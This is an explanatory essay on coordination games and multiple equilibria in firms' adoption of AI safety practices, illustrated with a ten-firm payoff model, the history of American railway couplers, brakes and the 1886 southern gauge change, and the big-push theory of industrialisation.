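# Coordination and multiple equilibria in the adoption of AI safety practices across firms

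## How one decision by many firms can settle in two ways

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much to do about safety. They can test a new model for dangerous abilities, pay outsiders to look for faults, or hold a model back until engineers have fixed it. These are safety practices, meaning measures that lower the risk from a firm's product or research but require it to spend money, move more slowly or give up sales. How worthwhile a practice is for one firm often depends on what its rivals do. A month of extra testing hurts a firm more if its competitors release their models immediately than if they are testing too.

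Economists study such decisions with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central concept is equilibrium, a pattern of choices in which no firm can gain by changing only its own. Some industries have only one equilibrium, while others have both a safe equilibrium, in which all or nearly all firms adopt the practice, and an unsafe one, in which few or none do. In these industries, the same firms with the same costs and customers can settle in either.

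The number of equilibria matters for policy because an industry can settle in the wrong one. A government can then order every firm to adopt by a single date (a simultaneous mandate), or adoption can spread firm by firm (gradual uptake). These routes differ in cost and in how long anyone must keep pressing firms to adopt. Much of the current interest concerns frontier developers, the few companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that build models at or near the highest level of capability. The theory predates this interest by decades and applies to any industry.

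### Ten firms and one safety practice

In a simple example, ten identical firms each decide whether to adopt a costly test before releasing a product. If k of a firm's nine rivals adopt the test, a firm that does not adopt it earns 0.5k million dollars a year. It gains a little from each rival that tests, perhaps because accidents that frighten customers away from the whole industry become rarer. A firm that adopts the test earns −4 + 1.4k million. The test and the delay cost it 4 million, and it gains 1.4 million for each rival that adopts, partly because there are fewer accidents and partly because fewer competitors are left to rush ahead. The gain from adopting is therefore −4 + 0.9k million.

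| Rivals adopting (k) | Earnings without adopting | Earnings with adopting | Gain from adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −2.6 | −3.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | −1.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

If no rival adopts, a firm would lose 4.0 by adopting, so it does not adopt. "None adopt" is therefore an equilibrium, and every firm earns 0. If all nine rivals adopt, a firm earns 8.6 by adopting and 4.5 by not adopting, so it adopts. "All adopt" is therefore also an equilibrium.

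The last column rises from top to bottom because one firm's gain from adopting grows as more of the others adopt, which economists call strategic complementarity. The gain turns positive when k reaches five. Five is therefore the critical mass, since once five firms have adopted, each of the remaining five gains by joining. But each of those five adopters has only four fellow adopters and would be 0.4 better off outside, so adoption can fall again if one of them leaves before a sixth firm joins. With six adopters, each has five fellow adopters and is better off staying.

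An industry in the "none adopt" equilibrium has a coordination failure, meaning that every firm would prefer another available equilibrium. All ten firms would prefer 8.6 to 0, but no firm can move the industry to the better equilibrium by itself.

### When the safe outcome does not hold by itself

If each adopting rival adds 0.9 to an adopter's earnings instead of 1.4, an adopter earns −4 + 0.9k. Each firm then earns 4.1 if all ten adopt, compared with 0 if none do. But a firm that drops out while the other nine continue earns 4.5, a gain of 0.4, and the gain from staying out is larger at every lower value of k. "None adopt" is therefore the only equilibrium. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm gains by not adopting whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all adopted.

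The two industries look alike at first. In both, no firm adopts the tests, a lone adopter would lose 4.0, and all ten firms would vote for a rule that bound them all. In the first industry, the government could repeal the rule once every firm had complied, and they would all keep testing because a firm that stopped would lose 4.1. In the second, firms would start to drop out after a repeal, so the government would have to keep inspectors and a penalty of more than 0.4 in place for as long as it wanted the tests to continue.

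The example is based on the diagrams that Schelling (1973) drew in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* for people who face an either-or choice. Schelling, an economist, began with professional hockey players, who kept playing without helmets after a stick injured a Boston player's brain. One player told *Newsweek* that he did not wear a helmet because the others did not, and that nobody would mind if the league required helmets. The Taipei Times (2005) reported that players who skate without helmets when free to choose almost always favour a helmet rule in secret ballots.

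Such votes show that players dislike the current outcome, but not which of the two situations they face. If a helmet reduces a player's speed or vision even when everyone else wears one, the league must enforce its rule indefinitely. If players go without helmets mainly because they don't want to look timid next to others who do the same, the rule could lapse after a few seasons and helmet use would continue. The same ambiguity arises when companies call for regulation of their whole industry.

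Schelling distinguished better outcomes that are self-enforcing once people reach them or confidently expect them from those that need coercion, an enforceable contract or some central decision. He thought this distinction more important than the prisoner's dilemma itself. He also showed that changing the size of the group can turn one kind of situation into the other. If the first industry shrinks to five firms, each firm has at most four rivals, so it earns 1.6 when all adopt and 2.0 if it alone drops out, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If the second industry grows to twelve firms, a firm with eleven adopting rivals gains 0.4 by adopting too, so a safe equilibrium appears. Group size has this effect only where the number of adopters matters rather than their share of the industry. In those cases, an industry with a handful of leading firms is more likely to have too few firms for safety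 to be self-enforcing.

### The price of getting there one firm at a time

In the first industry, which is stuck at "none adopt", a sponsor such as a government or a foundation could start gradual uptake by paying firms to adopt. If each firm looks only at who has already adopted, the first would lose 4.0 by adopting, so the sponsor must pay it 4.0. The second sees one adopter and needs 3.1, the third needs 2.2, the fourth 1.3 and the fifth 0.4. The sponsor pays these five firms 11.0 in total, and the other five then adopt without payment. The total is small compared with the 86 a year that the ten firms together earn at the safe equilibrium, but someone has to provide the money before any of the benefit arrives.

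The figure of 11.0 also assumes that the sponsor pays each firm only once, either because the others follow quickly or because a firm cannot easily undo its choice. If one firm joined each year and any adopter could drop out, the sponsor would have to cover the losses of all current adopters every year. These payments would be 4.0, 6.2, 6.6, 5.2 and 2.0, for a total of 24.0 instead of 11.0. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payments would never stop, because even after all ten firms had adopted, each would need 0.4 a year to stay, or 4.0 a year for the industry.

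A mandate that applies to all firms at once makes the subsidies unnecessary. Each firm expects the nine others to comply and finds compliance profitable, so if the mandate is credible, the regulator need never collect a fine. An agreement among the firms could have the same effect, even if some of them don't sign it. Four firms that adopt together each earn 0.2, slightly more than the 0 they earned before, though the six outsiders earn 2.0 and still prefer to stay out. Each of the four would earn 1.5 by breaking the agreement, so they need a binding contract. If five firms adopt together, the rest choose to adopt too. Schelling pointed out this difference between the smallest coalition that benefits its own members and the larger one that leads everyone else to join.

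Two changes to the assumptions make gradual uptake much cheaper. One is foresight. If the ten firms decide in a known order, publicly and irrevocably, and each can work out what the later ones will do, no subsidy is necessary. Even if the first four refused, the fifth would know that its own adoption would bring in the last five, so it would adopt and earn 3.0 instead of 0. The first firm, which can count on all nine others, adopts and earns 8.6. Laboratory experiments can test whether real people reason this far ahead.

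The other change is to let the firms' costs differ. In the original example every firm has a fixed cost of 4. Suppose instead that the costs rise in steps of 0.9, from −0.1 (a firm that would run the test anyway) to 8.0. The average is 3.95, almost the same as before, but the first firm now adopts alone. That gives the second firm a gain of 0.1 from adopting, which brings in the third, and so on through all ten. The unsafe equilibrium no longer exists, even without payments between firms. The chain is fragile, however. If the second firm's cost is 1.0 instead of 0.8, uptake stops at one adopter, though paying the second firm slightly more than 0.1 would restart it. Heal and Kunreuther, two economists who study protection against shared risks, call this kind of shift tipping. They show that when choices reinforce one another, an inefficient equilibrium can tip to one that everybody prefers.

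So the average cost of a practice is a poor guide to whether it can spread without outside help. How much the cost varies among firms matters as much, and so does the order in which firms adopt the practice.

### What complementarity guarantees

The numbers above are invented, and a reader may wonder how much hangs on them. Two papers established which features are general.

In *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, Cooper and John (1988) noticed that several very different models of how an economy can get stuck with high unemployment share the same structure. Each participant chooses a level of action, such as how much to produce, instead of a yes or no. V(eᵢ, e) is the payoff to participant i from choosing eᵢ when everyone else chooses e. There are positive spillovers if V rises with e, so that others' effort benefits i. Strategic complementarity is a separate property,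 which holds if the extra payoff from raising eᵢ grows with e. In the ten-firm example, the 0.5 that a non-adopter receives from each adopting rival is a spillover, and the 0.9 by which the gain from adopting rises is the complementarity.

Their first result is that there can be more than one equilibrium in which everybody acts alike only if there is complementarity. The proof uses a graph of one participant's best choice, on the vertical axis, against the common choice of all the others, on the horizontal axis. These equilibria are the points where the curve meets the 45-degree line. A curve that never rises can meet that line only once, so a curve that meets it twice must slope upward somewhere.

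Complementarity alone, however, is not enough to produce multiple equilibria. The curve must also have a slope of at least one somewhere, which means that a participant matches any increase by the others at least one for one. If the slope is always below one, there is only one equilibrium. Complementarity is also insufficient in the prisoner's dilemma among the ten firms, where the choice is yes-or-no and there is no smooth curve. The gain from adopting, −4 + 0.4k, rises with every adopter but never exceeds zero.

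Cooper and John also proved that with positive spillovers everybody prefers the equilibrium with the higher level of action. Even in the best equilibrium, participants do less than would be best for everyone, because they ignore the benefit to others. Firms that choose how many weeks to test, rather than only whether to test, could therefore reach the better of two equilibria and still test for less time than would suit them all.

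Two years later Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, dropped the assumptions that participants are alike and that their payoffs vary smoothly. They required, in essence, that each participant can rank its options from low to high and that complementarity holds. Such games, which mathematicians call supermodular, always have a highest and a lowest equilibrium. (The two coincide when there is only one.)

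The highest equilibrium can be found by starting with every firm adopting and letting each choose its best reply. Some may drop out. Because of complementarity, their departure can only weaken the case for adopting, so more may leave in the next round but none will return. Since firms only leave, the process must eventually stop, and it stops at an equilibrium. No equilibrium has more adopters, because a firm that adopts in another equilibrium also wants to adopt whenever at least as many rivals do, so it never drops out. Starting with no adopters and working upward gives the lowest equilibrium in the same way.

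Three further results bear on policy. First, if every participant benefits when others adopt more, the highest equilibrium is best for all of them and the lowest is worst. Second, anything that makes adopting more attractive to each firm, such as a cheaper test or a fine for going without, raises each of these equilibria or leaves it unchanged. Third, firms that learn by trial and error, under a very wide range of learning rules, end up between the two. This last result is informative only when the two equilibria are close together. In the first ten-firm industry they are "all adopt" and "none adopt", so it rules out nothing, and Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that their bounds are of little help in such games.

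A large field grew out of the two papers. *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024), a survey, traces it from work on lattices in the 1970s to current research. Of the original examples that Milgrom and Roberts listed, the closest to a safety practice is the adoption of technical standards, where each manufacturer that adopts a common interface often makes adoption more worthwhile for the next.

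### Reasons for complements and for substitutes in AI

Whether AI safety practices have this property depends on the practice. The most familiar reason to think some do is that caution can put a firm at a competitive disadvantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence, notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. That loss shrinks as more competitors delay too.

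*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes a similar point about research standards. A laboratory that alone invites hostile attempts to replicate its safety findings bears the expense and gets nothing back from its rivals. The paper calls this a classic coordination failure, but a lone adopter's loss is not enough to show one, since a lone adopter loses 4.0 in both of the ten-firm industries. The paper would also have to show that the laboratory would want to keep to the norms once its rivals had adopted them. It expects neither lone volunteers nor a government mandate to succeed, and proposes that publication venues and research funders introduce the requirements in stages.

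Shared facilities are another source of complementarity. An outside evaluator or a common test has fixed costs, so each additional user lowers the bill for the rest. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, suggested that developers jointly own an insurer, police one another through it, pool safety research and set minimum standards. Customers can also make a practice more worthwhile for each firm as more firms adopt it. When few suppliers publish test results, buyers infer nothing from a missing result, but once most suppliers publish them, buyers may treat a missing result as a warning.

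Other practices are likely to be strategic substitutes, meaning that a firm gains less from adopting as more of the others adopt. Suppose an adopter in the ten-firm industry earns 1 + 0.2k and a non-adopter still earns 0.5k. The gain from adopting is then 1 − 0.3k, which is positive with three adopting rivals and negative with four. The industry settles with four adopters, who earn 1.6 each, and six free-riders, who earn 2.0 each. If all ten adopted, each would earn 2.8. The industry has no critical mass to reach, and a subsidy to one firm may only lead another to stop.

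Safety research can work like this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes it as "essentially a public good" because it has large upfront costs and its results spill over to others. A developer may therefore wait for a rival to pay for a discovery and then use it. The paper also argues that requiring firms to join a joint insurer would amount to creating a joint research venture. Firms would then share the cost of research instead of each waiting for another to pay.

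Ordinary competition for customers can also make safety investments substitutes, meaning that a firm gains less from investing when its rivals invest more. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several firms that build competing products on one company's language model. Safety training reduces costly accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. When a rival's safety spending lowers its costs, the firm loses sales and profit, and its own safety spending then has fewer sales over which to pay off. The competing firms still generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, while the supplier of the underlying model may spend too little because it does not capture the full benefit. The analysis covers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks.

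The speed of development is a harder case. In a model of three laboratories, Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that when one laboratory slows down, the others slow down by less. Under other assumptions about the prize for winning, their responses may not reinforce restraint at all. A partial response is weaker than the one-for-one matching that Cooper and John found necessary for two equilibria, although their condition concerns how one participant responds when all the others move together.

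The probability of disaster can determine whether firms have one stable outcome or two. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses two developers who each either always play safe or always take risks, where taking risks carries some probability of a disaster that wipes out the risk-taker's earnings. Against a safe rival, a developer earns 59 by playing safe and 121.6 by taking risks if no disaster occurs. Against a risky rival, the figures are 5.4 and 68. Multiplying the risky earnings by the chance of avoiding disaster gives the expected earnings from taking risks, and comparing these with the safe earnings gives the equilibria. If the probability of disaster is below about 0.515, the only stable outcome is that both take risks. Above about 0.921, the only stable outcome is that both play safe. Between those values both outcomes are stable,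 and two developers who agree about the danger can end up in either.

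## American railway couplers and brakes, 1868 to 1900

In the decades after the American Civil War, inventors offered railways two devices that made freight work much safer, a coupler that joined cars automatically and a brake that the engine driver could work from the cab. Railways fitted both to passenger trains fairly soon, but freight trains took until about 1900, after Congress had set a single date for every company. The railways competed for traffic but also handed loaded cars on to one another, so a company's gain from either device depended on what its neighbours had fitted. The delay therefore looks like a coordination failure that the mandate fixed, though cost, weak liability and unfinished technology also explain part of it.

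### How one railway's equipment depended on another's

Most freight cars had link-and-pin couplers. A worker stood between two cars as an engine pushed them together, guided an iron link on one into the socket of the other, and dropped a pin through it. A worker who was inattentive for a moment could lose a finger, a hand or their life, according to the heritage group ORHF. Automatic couplers lock when the cars meet, and a worker can separate them by turning a rod at the side of the car, without stepping between the cars.

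An automatic coupler works fully only if the other car has a compatible one. Suppose that a share s of all freight cars have automatic couplers and that railway yards mix cars at random. An equipped car then meets another equipped car in a share s of its couplings, so the benefit of equipping one more car rises with the share already equipped, a property called strategic complementarity. Of all couplings, a share s² are fully automatic, (1 − s)² are link and pin on both sides, and 2s(1 − s) are mixed. When a fifth of the cars are equipped, only 4 per cent of couplings are fully automatic and 32 per cent are mixed. When half are equipped, the figures are 25 and 50 per cent.

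In *American Railway Management*, a collection of speeches he gave mostly as president of the American Railway Association, Haines conceded in 1892 that mixed couplings were harder to make than the old kind. If they were also one and a half times as dangerous, and automatic couplings were harmless, total danger would rise at first and return to its starting level only when half the cars had the new device. Haines doubted that mixed couplings injured more people, since workers probably took more care over them, but he too expected these injuries to fall rapidly only after the halfway point.

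Brakes made the railways depend on one another in a different way. Workers had slowed freight trains by turning hand brakes on top of the moving cars (McDonald, *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, 1993). George Westinghouse's air brake let the driver control the brakes from the engine. Compressed air keeps the brakes off, and a fall in pressure applies them (Linda Hall Library, *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*). The air passes through a pipe from car to car, so one car without a pipe cuts off every car behind it. If four cars in five have the pipe and stand in random order, the driver can operate the brakes of the tenth car only 13 per cent of the time, because all nine cars ahead of it must have the pipe (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13). Yard crews could put the equipped cars at the front, but sorting them took time.

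The exchange of cars also created a spillover. A railway that equipped its fleet protected workers on every line its cars visited, while its own workers still handled unequipped cars from other railways. Each railway would therefore have had a reason to let others go first even if complementarity had been weak.

### Twenty years of looking for a common coupler

Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869, and by 1880 railways had installed the automatic version on 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars, according to the Linda Hall Library. Railways adopted both air brakes and standard couplers first on passenger trains. Haines reported that by 1892 an inspector could send a passenger car without the standard coupler to a siding just by chalking a mark on it, though no law had required railways to adopt the coupler. Passenger trains were probably easier to equip, since a company could fit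 out a whole train and keep it together.

The officials who maintained rolling stock took up the problem for freight cars through their Master Car Builders' Association. In 1869 a member asked for couplers of a uniform height, because couplers that slid past each other let the cars crush the worker between them. The association set the height at 33 inches in 1871. Inventors then produced many self-acting couplers, but a member complained in 1878 that different kinds did not work together. In 1885 the association tested 42 designs at Buffalo and recommended 12 for further trial.

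Massachusetts passed a coupler law before anyone had settled on a standard. The 1884 law required approved safety couplers on new freight cars and on cars whose couplers needed repair. The state's railway commissioners approved several designs that would not couple with one another, so the law could not make the cars compatible. According to Haines, railways had fitted only 5,000 of the approved couplers by July 1888.

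Trials on freight trains in 1886 and 1887 showed that link-and-pin couplers could not work with power brakes, so a railway that wanted air brakes on its freight trains also needed new couplers. Westinghouse adapted his brake to long freight trains in about 1887, according to Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*. In the same year the car builders' executive committee recommended Ely Janney's type of coupler, and in 1888 the members endorsed it by 474 votes to 194.

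Janney's company agreed not to enforce its patents on the shape of the coupling surfaces against railways in the association, so other manufacturers could build couplers to fit. Webb notes in *The Economics Of Railroad Construction* that the automatic couplers in use around 1910 all had the same essential outline and differed only in their mechanisms and how they were fastened to the car. In October 1890 the railways' operating managers also adopted the standard, with 48 of the 50 voting companies in favour.

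These votes removed one possible cause of delay, uncertainty about what other railways wanted. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, showed how firms that would all prefer a new standard can still stay with the old one. If every firm knows that the others want the change, they all switch, much as in the ten-firm example with foresight. But if each firm knows only its own preference, a firm that mildly favours the new standard will follow others but not lead, since it might end up alone, and an industry made up of such firms never starts to switch. After 1890 every large American railway knew what most of the others preferred, so this uncertainty can't fully explain the remaining delay.

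Adoption did speed up. Haines estimated in April 1892 that companies had put the standard coupler on more than 200,000 cars, about a fifth of the total, and on perhaps four-fifths of cars under construction. He was arguing against a federal law and so had reason to estimate high, but his figures are consistent with counts by the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, which cover all cars and locomotives. Webb reports the Commission's figures for 1889 and 1910, and *Railway Equipment* reports those for 1903.

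| Date | Automatic couplers | Train brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 8% | under 12% |
| April 1892 (Haines's estimate) | about 20% | no figure |
| June 1896 | about 41% | about a third |
| June 1903 | 98.5% | 81.4% |
| 1910 | 99.3% | over 98% |

Adoption varied widely between companies, which the national averages do not show. By 1891 the Northern Pacific had air brakes on 75 to 80 per cent of its freight cars, according to Stanford University's *Chapter 7*, a set of notes to a railway history.

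### One date for every railway

The U.S. Congress's Safety Appliance Act of 1893 (*An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*) made it illegal from 1 January 1898 to haul a car in interstate traffic without automatic couplers. The rule for brakes was looser, requiring each train to have enough braked cars for the driver to control its speed without hand brakes. Every violation carried a penalty of 100 dollars.

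The Act also allowed a railway that had met the brake requirement to refuse cars without suitable brakes from connecting lines, so a railway that had not complied would lose more traffic as more of its neighbours did. It weakened employers' defence in court as well, because a worker injured by illegal equipment no longer counted as having accepted the risk by staying in the job.

The Commission could extend the deadline for good cause, and it first moved the date to the start of 1900. Numerous railways then asked for another year. The Commission allowed seven months, as Monthly Catalog's *Application of railroad companies for further extension of time* records, which made the final date 1 August 1900. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones Safety* attributes the delay to hard economic times, in which companies could not afford to withdraw their unequipped cars. (Legislators have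 since postponed deadlines for AI developers too.)

Even with the law in place, railways were slow to adopt automatic couplers at first. The share of equipment that had them grew by at least four percentage points a year between 1889 and 1892, by about five a year over the next four years, and by more than 57 points in total over the seven years after June 1896. The yearly injury figures, which McDonald reprints from a trade journal, suggest that much of this last rise came close to the final deadline.

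| Year | Trainmen employed | Killed in coupling accidents | Injured in coupling accidents | Injured per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 5,539 | 34.6 |
| 1896 | 162,876 | 157 | 6,457 | 39.6 |
| 1899 | 178,851 | 180 | 5,055 | 28.3 |
| 1900 | 191,198 | 188 | 3,803 | 19.9 |
| 1901 | 209,043 | 163 | 2,377 | 11.4 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 11.1 |

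Injuries fell by more than half between 1899 and 1901, while the number of trainmen grew by 17 per cent. The earlier drop, between 1893 and 1894, is harder to attribute to the new equipment, since railways were adding it slowly and the depression had reduced their workforce. The injury rate then rose until 1896. By that year about two-fifths of cars had the new coupler, so if yards combined cars at random, nearly half of all couplings would have joined a new coupler to an old one. The rise is consistent with these mixed couplings being more dangerous than the old kind, but busier yards could also have caused it.

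Deaths fell less steeply than injuries, from about 17 per 10,000 trainmen in 1893 to 7 in 1908. The trade journal suspected that better accident reporting had hidden part of the improvement.

### Other reasons for the delay

Incompatibility explains at most part of the thirty-year delay. Before about 1887, railways had neither a brake that worked well on long freight trains nor a coupler they agreed was fit for general use, and they adopted a common design only between 1888 and 1890. If the industry was stuck in a worse equilibrium than it could have reached, it was stuck for perhaps three to five years before Congress acted. Some of the earlier delay was also a coordination problem, but the problem then was agreeing on which design to choose.

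Railways were already adopting the standard coupler in 1893. Haines predicted that the companies that had led the change would soon be strong enough to refuse freight cars without it, as they already did with passenger cars. In effect, he was claiming that adoption was approaching a critical mass and would finish by itself. He may have been right, but the figures before 1896 do not show the acceleration he expected. At five percentage points a year, the railways would have reached 98 per cent in about 1908 instead of by 1903, prolonging the period of mixed couplings. The law's clearest contribution was probably to shorten that period.

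Some companies wanted to change but lacked the money. Haines estimated that new couplers would cost more than $25 million for over a million cars, or about $25 for a car he valued at $500. Railways with thin profits could not pay this out of income and had to wait until they could sell shares or bonds. A regulator's deadline does not by itself give such a company the money, which is one reason the extensions were hard to refuse.

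Weak liability made it cheaper for railways to wait. Aldrich's *Safety First* describes a legal system that minimised employers' responsibility for industrial accidents. If injuries had otherwise stayed at the 1893 level of 8,753 a year, and the new couplers had prevented three-quarters of them for ten years, the couplers would have cost roughly 400 dollars or less per injury prevented, before interest and repairs. Had railways paid that much to each injured worker, the industry as a whole could have recovered the cost through fewer claims. Because they often paid little or nothing, much of the benefit went to workers, who had no say in the purchase.

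If owners gained too little from safer couplers even when every railway had them, they faced a prisoner's dilemma, and the government would have had to keep enforcing the law. The spread of brakes is some evidence against a prisoner's dilemma. When Congress first set a minimum share of braked cars in each train in 1903, at 50 per cent, 81 per cent of all cars and locomotives already had the brakes. The Commission raised the minimum to 75 per cent in 1905 and 85 per cent in 1910. The comparison is imperfect, because a railway needs to equip more than half its fleet to be sure of half in every train, but it suggests that many companies wanted the brakes regardless of the law. Aldrich notes that the equipment raised productivity as well as safety.

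The Northern Pacific evidently found air brakes worthwhile before most other railways used them on freight cars. A company that kept many cars on its own long lines could get much of the benefit even if other railways didn't adopt the brakes. Such a company could start a chain of adoption like the one in the ten-firm example with unequal costs.

Usselman (1984), in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*, asks why the air brake spread so much more gradually on freight trains than on passenger trains, and points to many causes, including the public movement for railway safety, the organisation of the brakemen, the rise of effective federal regulation and technical problems with the brake. Aldrich traces the improvement to a campaign that a small group of regulators, workers and managers began in the 1880s. Both historians give politics and engineering a large role, alongside the railways' purchasing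 decisions.

Workers did not all favour the standard coupler either. In a poll of 1,948 New England railway employees who handled cars, 1,239 preferred an automatic version of the link and pin, and 585 preferred couplers of the car builders' type. Haines blamed habit, the awkwardness of mixed couplings and the workers' fear that safer work would attract new men to their jobs. He also noted that the workers' favourite could not be used with power brakes. The case for a coordination problem is therefore strongest for couplers after 1888, when railways had a workable design and most of them had voted for it. It is weaker for brakes, which some companies could use profitably by themselves.

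### The southern change of gauge in 1886

Haines opposed compulsion, but in 1891 he told the railways' association that it could best promote safety devices by arranging their "simultaneous adoption". His model was the day in 1886 when railways across the American South narrowed their tracks without a law requiring it.

Most southern railways set their rails 5 feet apart, while most of the country used 4 feet 8½ inches. Where the two systems met, workers had to unload freight or lift each car and change its wheels. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, recounts how the southern companies stopped their trains and, over about 36 hours from the early morning of 31 May, moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track. (Haines had put the distance at nearly 25,000 miles.) The new width of 4 feet 9 inches was close enough to the standard for trains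 to run straight through.

Gross uses a small model to explain why conversion required some coordination but no law. One railway runs from the border to a nearby town, and a second continues from there to a larger market. If the border railway converts alone, it saves the cost of transferring freight bound for the town, but freight for the larger market still has to change trains where the two railways meet. If the interior railway converts alone, freight for the larger market has to be transferred twice.

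The table shows the change in each company's profit, in arbitrary units, for one set of numbers that fits the model. Demand is 10 minus the price at the nearby town and 24 minus the price at the larger market. Carriage costs 1 per ton on each railway, each transfer costs 2 per ton, and conversion costs each company 9. The two railways equally split the profit on freight to the larger market.

| Who converts | Border railway | Interior railway |
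|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Border railway only | −1.0 | 0 |
| Interior railway only | −9.5 | −18.5 |
| Both | 9.5 | 1.5 |

There are two equilibria: neither railway converts, or both do. A far-sighted border railway might accept the loss of 1.0 from converting first, since the interior railway would then gain 1.5 by following. Gross acknowledges that southern railways might eventually have reached a common gauge in this way. Two major lines between the Midwest and the South had converted on their own, in 1881 and 1885.

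The others moved together because most of them belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway and Steamship Association. It had fixed prices and divided traffic since 1875, and it denied through traffic to railways that refused to join. Members agreed on the conversion at their convention in July 1885 and settled the details the following February. In Gross's model, the cartel also gave them a reason to pay for the conversion. If two parallel routes compete until prices equal costs, shippers receive all the savings and no railway can recover the cost of moving its rails. Joint conversion is therefore an equilibrium only if the railways fix prices. Real competition is rarely so complete, so this result probably overstates how necessary the cartel was.

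Price-fixing also affected who gained. Gross compared railways with steamships, which bypassed the breaks in gauge, using the cartel's traffic records for 52 routes from northern ports to southern cities. On the shorter routes, where transfers had made up a larger part of the cost, the railways' share of traffic rose from 40 to 56 per cent. Total shipments grew no faster there than on the longer routes, and a year after the change the cartel had changed almost none of its prices. By the end of June 1886, shares in the Louisville and Nashville, the South's largest railway, had returned 17 percentage points more than the general movement of railway shares would predict. Shares in interior railways showed no such gain. Most of the benefit apparently went to the owners of railways at the border, partly at the expense of steamship companies. Shippers got through trains at mostly unchanged prices.

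Couplers were harder to change by voluntary agreement than the gauge. They cost more than 25 million dollars, compared with Gross's estimate of at least 1.2 million for the gauge change, and many of their benefits went to workers instead of owners. The railways had voted for a standard in 1890 but set no date for completing the change, and in 1892 Haines could give only a personal opinion on when it would end. By then the southern cartel's methods were also unlawful, because Congress had banned the pooling of traffic in 1887 and combinations in restraint of trade in 1890. AI companies must now consider the same kind of law when they discuss joint safety measures. The cartel stopped circulating its traffic records in 1890 and had dissolved by 1897.

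## The big push and the evidence on industrialising all at once

The southern railways could narrow their tracks within two days because most belonged to a cartel that could set a date. Economists have long asked whether whole countries stay poor for lack of similar coordination. A factory needs customers with money, and in a poor country few people have money until other factories employ them. A country could then stay poor even though it has the workers and technology to be richer. The theory of the big push holds that many industries in such a country must invest together because none can profitably invest alone. Critics replied that growth usually starts in a few industries and spreads. Studies of South Korea, the Tennessee Valley and India have since found that temporary pushes can have lasting effects, though such effects alone do not show that an economy has two equilibria.

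### Rosenstein-Rodan's shoe factory

The theory began as a plan for Europe after the Second World War. In *Problems of Industrialisation of Eastern and South-Eastern Europe*, Rosenstein-Rodan (1943) estimated that 20 to 25 million of the region's 100 to 110 million people had too little work on the land, and considered how industry could employ them. Alacevich (2019) notes that economists often treat the article as the beginning of development economics.

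Suppose an investor moves 20,000 of these people into a large shoe factory. The factory must pay them much more than they lived on before, because they need more food, someone must bring it to town, and they now pay for housing. If they spent all their wages on shoes, they would buy 90 per cent of the factory's output, assuming a profit of 10 per cent. But they will spend most of their wages on other things, and the factory must find its customers among people who are as poor as before. If investors instead employ a million people in a range of industries that make most of what workers buy, each industry's workers become customers of the others.

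Rosenstein-Rodan gave other reasons for investing on a large scale. A firm that trains peasants for industrial work may lose its money when they leave for another employer, even though the training is profitable for industry as a whole. In an example he borrowed from the economist Allyn Young, a company dropped its plan for an underground railway because the fares would bring in too little. Another company bought the land and houses along the route, built the line, and made up the shortfall from the rise in property values. Young doubted that such gains should count, since property would lose value in the districts that people left. Rosenstein-Rodan replied that farmland would not lose value when underemployed people moved away.

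He therefore wanted planners to treat all the new industry "like one huge firm or trust". The region and its foreign creditors would each own half, and the creditors' governments would guarantee a 3 per cent dividend. The ten-year plan needed about £6,000 million, including money for farming, in a region with an annual income of £2,000 million. Even a bold programme would at best employ 70 to 80 per cent of the people without enough work.

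Rosenstein-Rodan thought that ordinary private incentives might be enough to sustain the region's industry once it had industrialised, but that it was hopeless to rely on them before then. In effect, he believed the region faced a coordination failure rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

### A model with higher factory wages

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1988; journal version 1989) turned this story into a model in *Industrialization and the Big Push* and found that it needs a condition Rosenstein-Rodan had not spelled out. The model assumes an economy with many sectors, each making one good, and L workers per sector. People divide their spending equally among the goods, so if income per sector is y, customers spend y on each good.

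In every sector, anyone can make one unit of the good by hand. These cottage workers compete, so a unit costs 1 and a worker earns 1. One firm in each sector can also build a factory. It needs F workers to set the factory up, and each further worker makes α units instead of one. Because people dislike factory work, the firm must pay each worker 1 + v.

The firm keeps its price at 1. If it charged more, customers would go back to the cottage workers, and if it charged less, it would gain nothing, because customers spend y on the good whatever it costs. To make y units it needs F + y/α workers, so its profit is

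π = y − (1 + v)(F + y/α).

Suppose each sector has 100 workers. A factory takes 20 workers to set up, regardless of output, but it doubles productivity (α = 2) and pays a wage premium of 50 per cent (v = 0.5). If no other sector has a factory, income per sector is 100. A lone factory sells 100 units and needs 50 workers to make them, plus the 20 who set it up. It pays these 70 workers 1.5 each, or 105 in total, and loses 5. No firm wants to build the first factory, so the economy can stay with cottage production.

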